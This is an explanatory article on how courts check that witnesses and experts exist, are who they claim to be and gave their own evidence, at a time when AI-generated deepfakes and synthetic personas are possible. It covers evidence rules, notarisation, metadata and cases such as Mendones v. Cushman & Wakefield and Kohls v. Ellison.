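# How courts can verify that witnesses and experts are real people

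## What a court has to establish about a witness

Witness verification means checking that the people whose evidence a court hears exist, are who they claim to be and are giving their own account. This used to take little effort because witnesses came to the courtroom, people there often knew them, and an impostor had to appear in person. Courts now take much of their evidence remotely, through recordings, written statements and video calls, and generative AI (software that produces new text, images, sound and video on request) can convincingly imitate a person in these formats.

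A *synthetic persona* is a person, either invented or modelled on a real one, whose face, voice, statements or documents come from AI. *Deepfake* is a narrower term for an image, recording or live video that someone has made or altered with AI and passes off as genuine. A synthetic persona can consist of just a signed statement and a plausible career history, with no deepfake involved.

### Four questions about one witness

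To ask whether a witness is "real" is to ask several things at once, and it helps to take them apart.

- Does this person exist? In March 2025 a man began to address a New York appeals court from a video screen, and within seconds the judges realised, as Fortune (2025) reported, that he was an AI-generated avatar.
- Is this the person named? An impostor who posed as a real barrister deceived both a court and its staff, according to a judge whose remarks the Jersey Evening Post printed.
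- Are the claimed qualifications true? Suppose a real engineer, correctly named, gives an opinion on a collapsed bridge on the strength of a licence that no board ever issued.
- Is the testimony the person's own? A claimant in the English High Court received answers through smart glasses linked to his phone while he was giving evidence, as the judge found in the case reported in Legal Futures' *High Court*.

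The avatar and the false barrister were posing as advocates, not witnesses, though neither deception depended on that role.

Each question needs its own kind of proof. A passport is good evidence that its holder exists and has a certain name, but it doesn't show whether the holder has a degree. Laimonas Jakstys, the man with the smart glasses, was a real party suing under his own name, so he would have passed any identity check. Opposing counsel raised concerns because he paused for a long time before answering, according to Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026). The judge also found that other people had drafted his written witness statement.

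### The rules a witness meets

Evidence reaches a court either as testimony, which a witness gives by answering questions, or as an exhibit, such as a contract, photograph or recording. Different safeguards apply to each. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern both in United States federal courts, and many states have modelled their own rules on them.

The *Federal Rules of Evidence*, in the U.S. House of Representatives' official print, treat every person as competent to be a witness unless the rules provide otherwise (Rule 601). Rule 603 requires witnesses to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". Rule 602 limits ordinary witnesses to matters they know personally, meaning what they saw, heard or did, and a witness's own testimony can be enough to prove that knowledge. Experts giving opinions are exempt from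 that limit, but Rule 702 requires them to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. After the side that called the witness finishes its questions, the other side may cross-examine on the subject of the testimony and anything that affects the witness's credibility, and may ordinarily ask leading questions.

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The rules define the maker of the statement, the *declarant*, as a "person". Courts exclude hearsay by default because nobody can cross-examine an absent declarant, but there are many exceptions, and several apply whether or not the declarant could have come to court. One exception can admit a recording of a bystander's startled exclamation. If the bystander was a synthetic persona, the jury may still hear the recording,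 because the main remaining obstacle is the requirement to show that it is genuine.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026. Before the change, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement was exempt from the hearsay rule only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or other proceeding. The amended rule drops that condition, as long as the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about the statement. An informal recording in which a witness appears to contradict their testimony can therefore be used as evidence that the recorded statement is true, even if the recording is a forgery that nobody has detected.

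*Authentication* means showing that an exhibit is genuine. Rule 901(a) requires the *proponent*, the party offering the exhibit, to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the exhibit is what the proponent says it is. The party that objects is the *opponent*.

That phrase sets a low standard. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. For most other preliminary questions, including whether a witness is qualified, the judge must personally find the fact more likely than not, a higher standard called the *preponderance of the evidence*. If a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a recording is authentic, it still goes to the jury under the lower standard if reasonable jurors could put the chance above 50 per cent, but the judge would exclude it under the higher one.

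The higher standard comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Bourjaily v. United States*, and is not in the text of Rule 104(a), which governs these questions. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the federal rules, recommended seeking public comment on a sentence that would add the standard to the rule. It is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c), which would apply the higher standard to an item if the opponent gives real grounds to think that AI fabricated it.

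### Why authentication passes over the live witness

Rule 901 concerns "an item of evidence". According to the drafters' notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), the rule's examples relate mostly to documents, with some attention to voice communications and computer printouts. None of the ten examples describes a person in the witness box.

According to the same notes, a telephone caller's bare assertion of identity is not enough to authenticate a conversation. The proponent needs other evidence, such as a listener who recognises the voice or talk of facts that only the supposed caller would know. If the witness placed the call to a number assigned to the person in question, the drafters accepted self-identification by whoever answered, because the listing was itself some evidence of identity. Oddly, Rule 901 has no equivalent requirement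 for a witness who takes the stand and states a name.

A court tests the name a witness gives through the oath, the other side's questions and the judge's control of the hearing. Rule 611 gives the court reasonable control over how lawyers examine witnesses, so as to make the procedure "effective for determining the truth". Rule 614 allows the judge to question any witness and to call others. In deciding whether a witness is qualified, the judge may also consider material that would not be admissible before a jury. A judge who doubts a witness's identity can ask for a passport or hear from someone who knows the witness. But the judge does not have to use these powers, and in practice they are used only after somebody has become suspicious. These checks are weaker over a video link, because the court is treating a signal as a person, much as it would with a telephone call.

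### What stood in for identity documents

The Federal Rules of Evidence do not require a witness to produce an identity document. This was reasonable while other safeguards made impersonation difficult, though they were not designed to do so.

Physical presence was probably the most important safeguard against impostors. An impostor had to be a real person of roughly the right age and appearance, willing to sit in a public room opposite people who, in many cases, had dealt with the real witness. In a dispute over a building contract, for example, the defendant has usually met the plaintiff's foreman.

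When the parties had not met someone, local people who knew that person provided the same protection, and the rules still partly reflect this. Rule 803(19) accepts a person's reputation among family, associates or the community as proof of birth, marriage or ancestry. Rule 901(b)(5) lets anyone identify a voice if they have heard it in circumstances that connect it with the speaker. Such proof works well for a person with neighbours but helps little with a witness in another country whom no one on either side has met.

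Lawyers have, in effect, vouched for the people they called. Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Denver wrote that federal courts "rely upon the assistance of attorneys as officers of the court", in a ruling that sanctioned two lawyers for a filing with more than two dozen mistakes, including citations of cases that AI had invented (Michigan Public, 2025). A lawyer's assurance protects the court only to the extent that the lawyer has checked. Courts don't have even that assurance when a party has no lawyer. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, an article for the National Center for State Courts, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe AI-generated evidence as chiefly a problem in those cases. They know of no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting such evidence, though they count more than 200 instances of false AI-generated citations or quotations from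 legal professionals.

Courts have also relied on the fear of prosecution for perjury, which deters witnesses whom the authorities can find afterwards. An invented witness can't be jailed, and before the person operating the persona can be, the court must find out who that is.

Government Technology reported the view that sorting real from forged evidence could take up a great deal of court resources, and that courts have often not seen it as their role. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group whose work is covered in Legal Futures' *‘Deepfake’ warning over online courts*, warned that manipulated video makes it hard for remote courts to verify litigants and witnesses. The group also pointed out that verification can mean demanding sensitive personal information.

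### Making a synthetic persona

Face-swapping software processes video frame by frame. It finds the face, reduces its pose and expression to a set of numbers, and uses a trained model to draw a different face with the same pose and expression. It then blends the new face into the picture, matching skin tone and lighting. Early systems needed many images of the target and long training for each new face, but later ones can work from a single photograph. If the computer processes each frame quickly enough, the operator can appear with the new face during a live call, and the calling program receives the altered video as though it came from an ordinary webcam.

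Voice cloning works similarly. A model trained on many speakers takes a short sample of the target's speech and extracts the features that make the voice recognisable. It then produces new speech with those features, either from typed text or by converting the operator's speech. To invent a person, the operator needs no target, since image and speech generators can produce a face and a voice that belong to no real person.

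Documents are even easier to fake. A language model can write the statement, the letters or the career history, and an image generator can produce the letterhead, the screenshot or the identity card. These tools challenge an assumption behind Rule 902, under which documents bearing an official seal and signature need no further proof of authenticity. The drafters' notes, reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, justify the rule on the grounds that forgery is a crime and detection is "fairly easy and certain". Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, has described how a forgery could escape detection. Someone generates a false vehicle title, a county clerk without the expertise to recognise it enters it in the records, and a litigant then obtains a genuine certified copy. Heaton and colleagues raise the same concern about vital records, the registers of births, marriages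 and deaths that people use to prove they exist.

According to the same article, making such a fake takes moments of work and an inexpensive monthly subscription to one of several common AI services. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed AI-made footage of a real person as her testimony. The article calls that video "incredibly primitive", and CivAI, where Heaton works, made a better one with a popular consumer model. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also writes, in the note to its draft rule, that any member of the public can now make a deepfake "with little effort and expense". The University of Colorado Boulder (2025), presenting a report by 20 experts, likewise described fraudulent witness testimony as remarkably easy to create with new video generators.

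All this evidence concerns recorded clips and documents. Neither Heaton and colleagues nor the committee estimated the price of a live face swap or cloned voice that can withstand questioning. Live impersonation is harder because the operator must improvise answers while the software keeps pace, so the price of a recorded clip is not a sound estimate of what a fake witness would cost.

### How often federal judges have met the problem

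The best available count comes from a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the United States federal courts. The rules committee requested the survey in December 2025 to help it decide whether Rule 901 needed amending. The Center invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims, to respond between 15 and 30 January 2026. Its 25 March memorandum on the survey is in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

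In all, 931 judges answered, a response rate of 45 per cent. The main question was whether any litigant in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Fifteen said yes, 914 said no and two left it blank. Of the fifteen, ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. Most of the challenges were in civil cases.

The researchers also asked whether a challenger should have to make some initial showing before the judge looks further. Of the 905 judges who answered and had never faced a challenge, 82 per cent would require one. Of the 17 who had faced a challenge, including two who skipped the main question, eight had required one and nine had not. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 55 per cent favoured amending the rules, compared with five of the fifteen who had. Fifteen judges are too few for this to be more than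 a hint of what experienced judges think.

The committee relied on this low count of fifteen judges, and on the scarcity of reported cases, in deciding that an amendment is not warranted for now. Its May report describes the fifteen as having "dealt with deepfake issues", but the Center asked only about litigants' challenges to recordings and photographs. The question left out live witnesses and written documents, and a judge who noticed a fake unprompted, as the judge in *Mendones* did, had no reason to answer yes. The survey would have missed *Mendones* anyway, because it reached only federal judges and the case was in state court.

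A challenge also does not prove that the evidence was fake. The Center could trace four of the cases. One involved an expert report that came too late for the court to consider, and another involved a zoomed-in clip of footage already in evidence, which the researchers did not regard as the kind of manipulation at issue. In a third, they found no dispute on the docket. The figure may therefore include complaints about genuine recordings, and it omits every fake that nobody suspected.

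The fourth case, *United States v. Hernandez*, illustrates that omission. An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person.

The government moved to dismiss the case without explanation, and the docket contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The memorandum does not state whether AI produced the evidence. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* infers that the most consequential fabrications may never reach the docket. This fabrication came to light in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

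## Checking written and recorded statements

The informant in *Hernandez* was a real person, whom prosecutors could find and charge. With a written statement, a court may have only a name, a signature and a telephone number, all supplied by the party relying on it. Judges rely heavily on such statements. When a party moves for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, both sides usually prove their facts with written statements, and if the motion succeeds, the witnesses never appear in court. In an English civil trial, a witness who attends normally confirms their written statement and is then questioned straight away by the other side.

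### What a signature proves

An *affidavit* is a written statement whose maker swears or affirms, before someone authorised to take oaths, that it is true. In the United States that person is usually a notary public, a state-commissioned official who certifies what signers did. A notary can identify a signer by knowing them personally, inspecting an identity document or accepting the oath of somebody who knows them. The notary does not check whether the contents are true. Some notarised papers involve no oath, because the signer only acknowledges having signed.

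Federal law also lets a witness submit a written statement without a notary. Under 28 U.S.C. 1746, an unsworn declaration has the same force as an affidavit for most purposes if the signer dates it and states under penalty of perjury that it is true. A signer outside the country must add that the penalty arises under United States law. Nobody has to watch the signing or check the signer's identification. California has a similar statute for its own courts.

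Most US states now also allow remote online notarisation, in which the signer appears before the notary by video. The notary must first carry out *identity proofing*, which means confirming that the signer exists and is the person named. Typically, software checks an image of the signer's identity document for tampering, and the signer answers questions drawn from credit files and public records. The notary compares the face on screen with the document and records the session, and many states require the notary to keep the recording for ten years. A thief who has bought someone's personal data may be able to answer the questions, and the video appearance has the same problems as any other video link. However, the opposing party can ask for the recording, which an in-person notarisation does not produce.

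| Form of statement | What it shows about the signer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsworn declaration | Someone put this name to the text | Whether the named person exists, or knows of the statement |
| Affidavit or other notarised paper | Someone appeared and satisfied a notary | Whether the identity document, and the notary's stamp, are genuine |
| Remotely notarised paper | Someone on a video call passed the identity checks | Whether the face was real and the answers were the signer's own |
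| Audio or video statement | Nothing by itself, though it supplies a face or voice to compare | Who spoke, when, and whether anyone spoke at all |

An image generator can copy a notary's stamp. Forgers have a reason to do this because, under Rule 902, a party offering a document with a proper certificate of acknowledgment doesn't need to give further proof that it is authentic. An opponent can look up the notary in the state's register and ask whether the notary remembers the signing or recorded it in a journal.

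### From a telephone number to a court order

Checking should start with contact details that do not come from the proponent. In federal civil cases, each side must disclose the name and, if known, the address and telephone number of people whose evidence it may use, but whoever invented a fake declarant will answer that number. The opponent's lawyer or an investigator should therefore look for another way to reach the person, such as through an employer's switchboard, a licensing board or a public register. The proponent's lawyer should do the same before filing anything, since the client may have supplied the witness. It is a bad sign if the employer has never heard of the person or if every trace of the person leads back to the proponent. Some real people, such as recent immigrants and people hiding from a violent partner, leave few traces, so a search that finds nothing is only a reason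 to keep checking.

Next, somebody has to speak to the declarant. The caller asks whether the person signed the statement, how it was written, and about some detail that the statement omits but the real person would know. American conduct rules generally forbid lawyers to contact someone who has their own lawyer in the matter unless that lawyer consents. It is safer for an investigator to make the call, because a lawyer who alone hears a witness deny a signature may have to testify about it and withdraw from the case. Such a denial is the clearest sign of a problem. The result is more ambiguous if the declarant will send messages but never talk, or if the party says the declarant has recently died.

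The third check is on the files, including their *metadata*, which is information inside a file about the device, date and software that produced it. The opponent should request the original from the device that made it, because messaging services often remove metadata from the copies they deliver. The message that delivered the file also helps, because the sender, the recipient and the service provider may each hold a copy, and a forger would have to alter all of them. For a written statement, the opponent can request the drafts, the covering email and the log kept by an electronic signing service. Warning signs include a creation date later than the supposed recording and a party who can produce only screenshots.

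However, metadata can mislead. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, warns that AI is increasingly able to manipulate metadata. The report cites the case against Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin. The High Court found that he had forged documents on a large scale.

A judge, a lawyer or someone who knows the declarant can compare the disputed recording with others of the declarant, which should come from a source that the proponent does not control. A mismatch in accent or gesture is more informative than a match, because a voice cloned from public recordings will resemble them.

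Finally, a party can insist on questioning the person who made the statement. In the United States, the opposing party can take a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, and can subpoena an unwilling witness, though a federal subpoena generally compels attendance only within 100 miles of where the person lives, works or regularly does business. A federal judge can also hear live testimony on a motion instead of relying on written evidence. In England, if the court allows cross-examination of a witness who has given written evidence and the witness doesn't attend, the party relying on the statement can't use it without the court's permission. Failure to attend doesn't prove that the witness is invented, since real witnesses may be ill or afraid, but the judge doesn't need to decide whether the witness is real to apply the English rule.

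### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court in California had to do much of this checking herself. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, suing without a lawyer, moved for summary judgment in March 2025. eDiscovery Today lists nine of their exhibits that the judge suspected someone had made or altered with generative AI.

Two of them, exhibits 6A and 6C, were videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to give evidence. Haas also appeared in exhibit 36, which looked like footage of a real encounter, so the judge could compare it with them. In the suspect videos, the face had little expression and the picture seemed to loop. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be reached. According to Michael Berman, writing for EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic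 evidence, the judge found that this "reinforced" the court's suspicion.

On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end their case or refer them for prosecution, and to answer a list of questions under oath. Maridol Mendones replied that all the videos marked 6A to 6D involved AI and blamed Haas for providing the testimonial.

The judge found that both videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, were deepfakes. She wrote that the figures in them bore only "a passing resemblance" to Haas when compared with exhibit 36. The accent, volume, gestures and choice of words were different, pauses were missing where a speaker would make them, and the mouth did not move with the words. She also found that a photograph, supposedly from a doorbell camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. Two screenshots, which the plaintiffs said came from different messaging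 services, had the same menu bar. Berman reports that the judge remained suspicious of four other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

The judge thought a financial penalty was too light a sanction because fabricated testimony went beyond the invented case citations that other courts had dealt with, and it forced overworked courts to spend time working out what was real. She called excluding the exhibits "effectively toothless", since other fakes might get past both the court and the defendants. She considered referral for prosecution "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial"; the second objection was presumably that the defendants would still face the lawsuit. Dismissal stopped the plaintiffs from pursuing the case they had tried to win with false evidence, and Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* records that she also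 meant it to deter others. The plaintiffs contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September 2025, and she dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again.

The court caught these fakes in unusually favourable conditions, because they were crude and the plaintiffs had filed footage of the real woman in the same bundle. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge quoted by Legal Futures, warned that the technology was already good enough that many judges would struggle to tell fake footage from real. Berman's long extracts from the order include nothing from Haas herself. Maridol Mendones claimed that Haas had sent the video, and calling Haas on an independently obtained number would have tested that claim more directly than anything in the file.

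### What the iPhone could and could not show

The judge found Maridol Mendones's explanation for the robotic figure unbelievable, partly because of the phone used to record the video. According to the metadata of exhibit 6A, it was an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, and the video came from its rear camera. On iPhones, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, requires iOS 18 and a 15 Pro or later model.

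The conclusion doesn't follow. Apple Intelligence is one product among many, and in iOS 18 it offered writing help and stylised still pictures, not footage of a person talking. Anyone can generate a video on a website and transfer it to a phone of any age. Metadata doesn't prove which device recorded a video either, because free software can rewrite those fields or copy them from another file. A person could even use an old iPhone to film a screen playing a deepfake, which would give the false testimony accurate metadata.

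The judge made this point only on the assumption that the metadata was true. Elsewhere in the order, she suspected that someone with editing access had added some of it later, partly because it contained a copyright claim, which such data does not normally include. That suspicion removes the basis for relying on the phone model.

Berman compares the reasoning to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a 2021 federal case in New York. A defence expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji that appeared in an allegedly harassing message. The phone's software mattered there because the plaintiff relied on an image of what that phone had supposedly displayed. In *Mendones*, the phone needed only to have held the file, if it was involved at all.

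A narrower argument works. If the metadata attributes a video to a camera and the party swears that AI made it, the two accounts conflict whatever the phone model, and the party should have to explain why. The conflict would not show who had altered the file, and in principle that could have been Haas. To find out, the court would have needed the message in which Haas supposedly sent the video, the phone, and any account with a video-generation service. Even without any of this, the comparison with exhibit 36 and Maridol Mendones's own sworn answer that AI was involved support the finding that the videos were fake.

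### False papers in genuine records

In Judge Yew's example, a clerk enters a false vehicle title in the records and later certifies a copy of it. The clerk certifies only that the copy matches the record, which is true even when the record is false. Under Rule 902, a court can then admit the certified copy without further proof of authenticity.

The hearsay rules go further for papers that affect property, such as deeds. Rule 803(14) allows the public record of such a document to prove what the original said and that the people named in it signed and delivered it. Once a clerk has recorded a forged deed, the record can therefore serve as evidence that the owner signed. Recording offices can do little to prevent this because they mostly check formal requirements, such as the fee, a legible description and a notary's certificate. Yew was describing a possibility, but people were recording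 forged deeds long before generative AI, which lowers the skill needed to make a convincing one.

The opponent can respond to a certified copy by checking where the original came from. The office that issued the copy can say when the paper arrived, who submitted it and who paid the fee. The body that should have issued the original can compare it with its own files. For a vehicle title, the state's motor vehicle department can look up the title number and the vehicle's identification number. An entry made just before the lawsuit is suspicious, and more so if the issuing body has no matching record.

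Other agencies rely on birth certificates to issue identity documents, so a false entry in a register of births can lead to genuine documents for a person who does not exist. A notary who later inspects one of them will see a genuine card. The best test is to look for records that schools, employers or doctors would have made independently over a real person's life.

### Limits on statements that AI has drafted

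Checking a witness's identity does not show who wrote the statement, because a real witness can sign, under the right name, one that software wrote. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in September 2026, a police officer had uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the officer asked for the "most impactful" victim statement possible, one that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The court called this deplorable and said that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. It did not change the sentence, because the sentencing judge had seen through the rhetoric and used only two facts that the victim had really given, that her attacker wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her.

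The Supreme Court of New South Wales bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, under Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since 3 February 2025. The aim, according to Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*, is to avoid embellishing or diluting the witness's evidence. According to By Lawyers, each document must also state that AI did not generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party may ask permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit to a statement, according to the Civil Justice Council's summary. Neilson (2024) reported in *‘Not a substitute’* that lawyers who break the ban risk contempt proceedings and the loss of the evidence, and that Chief Justice Andrew Bell kept the ban for both open and closed AI models despite objections. The Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard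 justice* supports the limits, citing the risk that AI will contaminate statements with material that is not properly in evidence.

Other courts in the state have adopted the note, most recently the Local Court in January 2026. The rule may still change. Bell (2025), in *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, invited the profession to make submissions on it by 18 December 2025, and UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists it as still under review. The Supreme Court of Victoria is more permissive. Its practice note allows AI tools, partly to support access to justice, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*.

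England and Wales has proposals but no rule yet. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council suggested that lawyers should declare that they had not used AI in preparing witness statements for trial. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) took the proposal to mean that AI should not generate, edit or even rephrase any part of a statement. The final report, in October, is looser. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The working group said it was concerned with the result, not the tool, and Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that the declaration would not bar any particular product. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would still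 have to write the declaration into a practice direction.

Critics of the proposal focus on the word "influenced". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could fall within it. Their worry is reasonable, but a narrower word would miss real cases. For example, a rule confined to drafting would not cover the case described in *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026), in which a trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents.

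Others doubt that AI needs its own rule. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that the working group itself, in a July 2026 update on the consultation's findings, noted that many of the concerns were about how people prepare and test evidence generally. The group asked whether statements of truth and cross-examination might be enough. Police officers and solicitors have always written statements for witnesses, and Dolan and Hill consider this proper as long as the contents are the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness has read and adopted them. They argue that the fault in *Gibson* was the officer's purpose, and that AI was only the means. A declaration would probably still help a little, because it would give the cross-examiner a specific question to ask and make a false answer easier to prove.

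The declaration would do nothing against an invented witness, since whoever writes the statement will also add the declaration. The Civil Justice Council did not set out to solve that problem, and its interim report excludes the deliberate use of AI to put false evidence before a court. It also excludes people who conduct their own cases, for whom the final report now calls for urgent guidance. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* would have fallen under both exclusions.

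## Checking that an expert exists, is qualified and wrote the report

Expert witnesses should be easier to check than ordinary ones because they claim a public career. A bystander at a car crash may appear in few records, but an engineer who gives an opinion on the brakes should have a degree, an employer, colleagues who know the work and perhaps a licence. People outside the case can confirm or deny each of these claims. However, people tend to look first at a website, a professional profile or a list of articles, which the expert usually supplied.

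### From the disclosure to the deposition

In federal civil cases, Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires any expert hired to testify to prepare and sign a written report, which the opposing party can use to start checking the expert. Besides the expert's opinions, their basis and the fee, the report must list the expert's qualifications, all publications from the previous ten years, and all cases in which the expert testified at a trial or deposition in the previous four years. Experts who weren't hired for the lawsuit, such as a patient's own doctor, usually don't have to write a report, so the opposing party has less information to check.

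A licence is the quickest thing to check if the expert's profession requires one, though most economists and computer specialists don't need one. State boards publish registers of doctors, engineers and accountants, and the opponent should search the board's own site instead of following a link in the expert's CV. A listing in the federal directory of health provider numbers is weaker evidence, because providers enter their own details and the agency that runs the directory warns that a number does not show that its holder is licensed.

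The next step is to confirm the expert's job and degrees with the employer and the university, again using independently found contact details. Many American universities confirm degrees through a central service, the National Student Clearinghouse. The opponent's lawyer should ask the institution rather than the expert, because courts generally disapprove of private contact with the other side's expert. The lawyer who hired the expert can make direct contact, and should call the named person at work before filing anything, because an impostor may have used a real expert's name and licence number.

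Articles that an expert claims to have published should appear on the journal's own site under the same name and affiliation. Citation counts are weak evidence because they can be faked. In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé made an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, one of the most cited scientists on Google Scholar by posting about a hundred computer-generated papers that cited one another.

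The list of past testimony is probably the hardest part to fake, because the opposing lawyer in each listed case should remember the expert or have a transcript. The court's docket is a less reliable check, since an expert who gave a deposition in a case that later settled may not appear there. A forger can avoid these checks by listing no cases, but a real expert testifying for the first time would also have an empty list, so an empty list only means that the other checks matter more.

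Finally, the opponent can depose the expert and, at trial, ask about qualifications before the judge decides whether to allow the opinion. Good questions are about details of the expert's career, such as who supervised the thesis or why the expert left a particular post, and the examiner needs to know some of the answers already. Testing textbook knowledge is less useful because a chatbot can supply it to anyone who is secretly receiving help, as the claimant with the smart glasses was.

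A false online history defeats some of these checks, and a borrowed identity defeats others.

| Check | Invented person with a good online history | Impostor using a real expert's name |
|---|---|---|
| Website, profile and press quotations | Passes | Passes |
| Licence register | Fails, if the profession needs a licence | Passes |
| Employer or university, independently contacted | Fails | Passes, unless someone reaches the real person |
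| Articles on an established journal's site | Usually fails | Passes |
| Lawyers from the listed past cases | Fails, unless the list is empty | Fails only if they see or hear the impostor |
| Questions about the career | Depends on the examiner's preparation | Likely to fail on details the real expert never published |

### Invented experts, so far in the press

*Named* (Waugh, 2026), published by the trade title Press Gazette, lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in British newspapers, magazines and websites. It leaves out real people who exaggerate their knowledge. The motive for inventing experts was usually commercial, because a link from a newspaper's site raises a company's ranking in search results.

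The experts often had little online history. Three related companies offered more than 20 experts on subjects from gardening to interior design, but the experts had no social media accounts and customers had no way to book them. One supposed nutritionist had a LinkedIn page without a photograph or employment history, and a company website showed her behind what looked like a three-foot banana. Pressflow, which connects journalists with sources, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted that they were authentic. *Virtual reality* (Waugh, 2025) reports that an earlier commentator declined to provide credentials when Press Gazette asked for them.

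In June 2025, the Belgian broadcaster VRT revealed that Elle's Belgian edition had published articles under AI-generated identities. One of them, "Femke", claimed to be an experienced psychologist. "Psychologist" has been a legally protected title in Belgium since 1994, according to the Commission of Psychologists' *AI-generated "fake psychologists" in the media*. A single enquiry to the Commission, which regulates the profession, would therefore have exposed her.

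No court ruling appears to have found that an expert witness did not exist, but cases could have gone unrecorded, because many trial-court rulings are never published and a party whose expert came under suspicion would have every reason to withdraw the report. Still, inventing an expert is harder for a lawsuit than for a newspaper, because a journalist on a deadline may quote an email from a stranger, while a law firm normally collects an expert's taxpayer number and bank details, and the expert can expect hours of hostile questions. A fake expert is probably most likely to escape detection when a claim settles on the written reports, before anyone has questioned the experts.

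Exlitem's *Attorney Files Affidavit From a Dead Expert Witness Court Issues Show Cause*, on the blog of a company that serves litigators, describes the closest case to one involving a nonexistent expert. In that insurance case, a lawyer filed evidence from a real expert who had died, and the court wanted to know whether the lawyer knew this before filing. Checking a licence register would not have revealed the death if the board had not yet updated it, but telephoning the expert's office would have.

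### Kohls v. Ellison

The proven cases involve real experts who let AI write part of their evidence. These experts pass every check in the table because their identity, degree and job are genuine. In such cases, courts need to check whether the opinion is the expert's own and whether its sources exist.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement during the case. The state's attorney general responded with declarations on the dangers of deepfakes from two professors, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford.

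The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Hancock's declaration contained fabricated material. When the attorney general's office asked him about it, he admitted that it cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it. He normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but he had not done so for the declaration. He stood by the points the false citations were meant to support.

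In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not dispute his expertise, which the plaintiffs also seemed to concede. She did not object to his using AI for research either. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that the false citations shattered "his credibility with this Court". She refused to consider a corrected version. She did not exclude West's declaration, which had no such errors.

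She also suggested that the reasonable inquiry Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires of lawyers before they file a paper might now include asking witnesses whether they had used AI and how they had checked its output. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, an article on the Louisiana State University law review's site, similarly concludes that a lawyer can no longer accept an expert's report blindly.

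The state defeated the request for an injunction even with Hancock's declaration excluded. In a separate ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, an issue that did not depend on the expert evidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld that result in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) because Kohls had no standing to sue and Franson had waited more than sixteen months to seek the order. The appeal judges did not discuss Hancock's declaration, so the exclusion ruling, which lawyers quote more than any other on this subject, remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case.

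### How much of the evidence falls with a false citation

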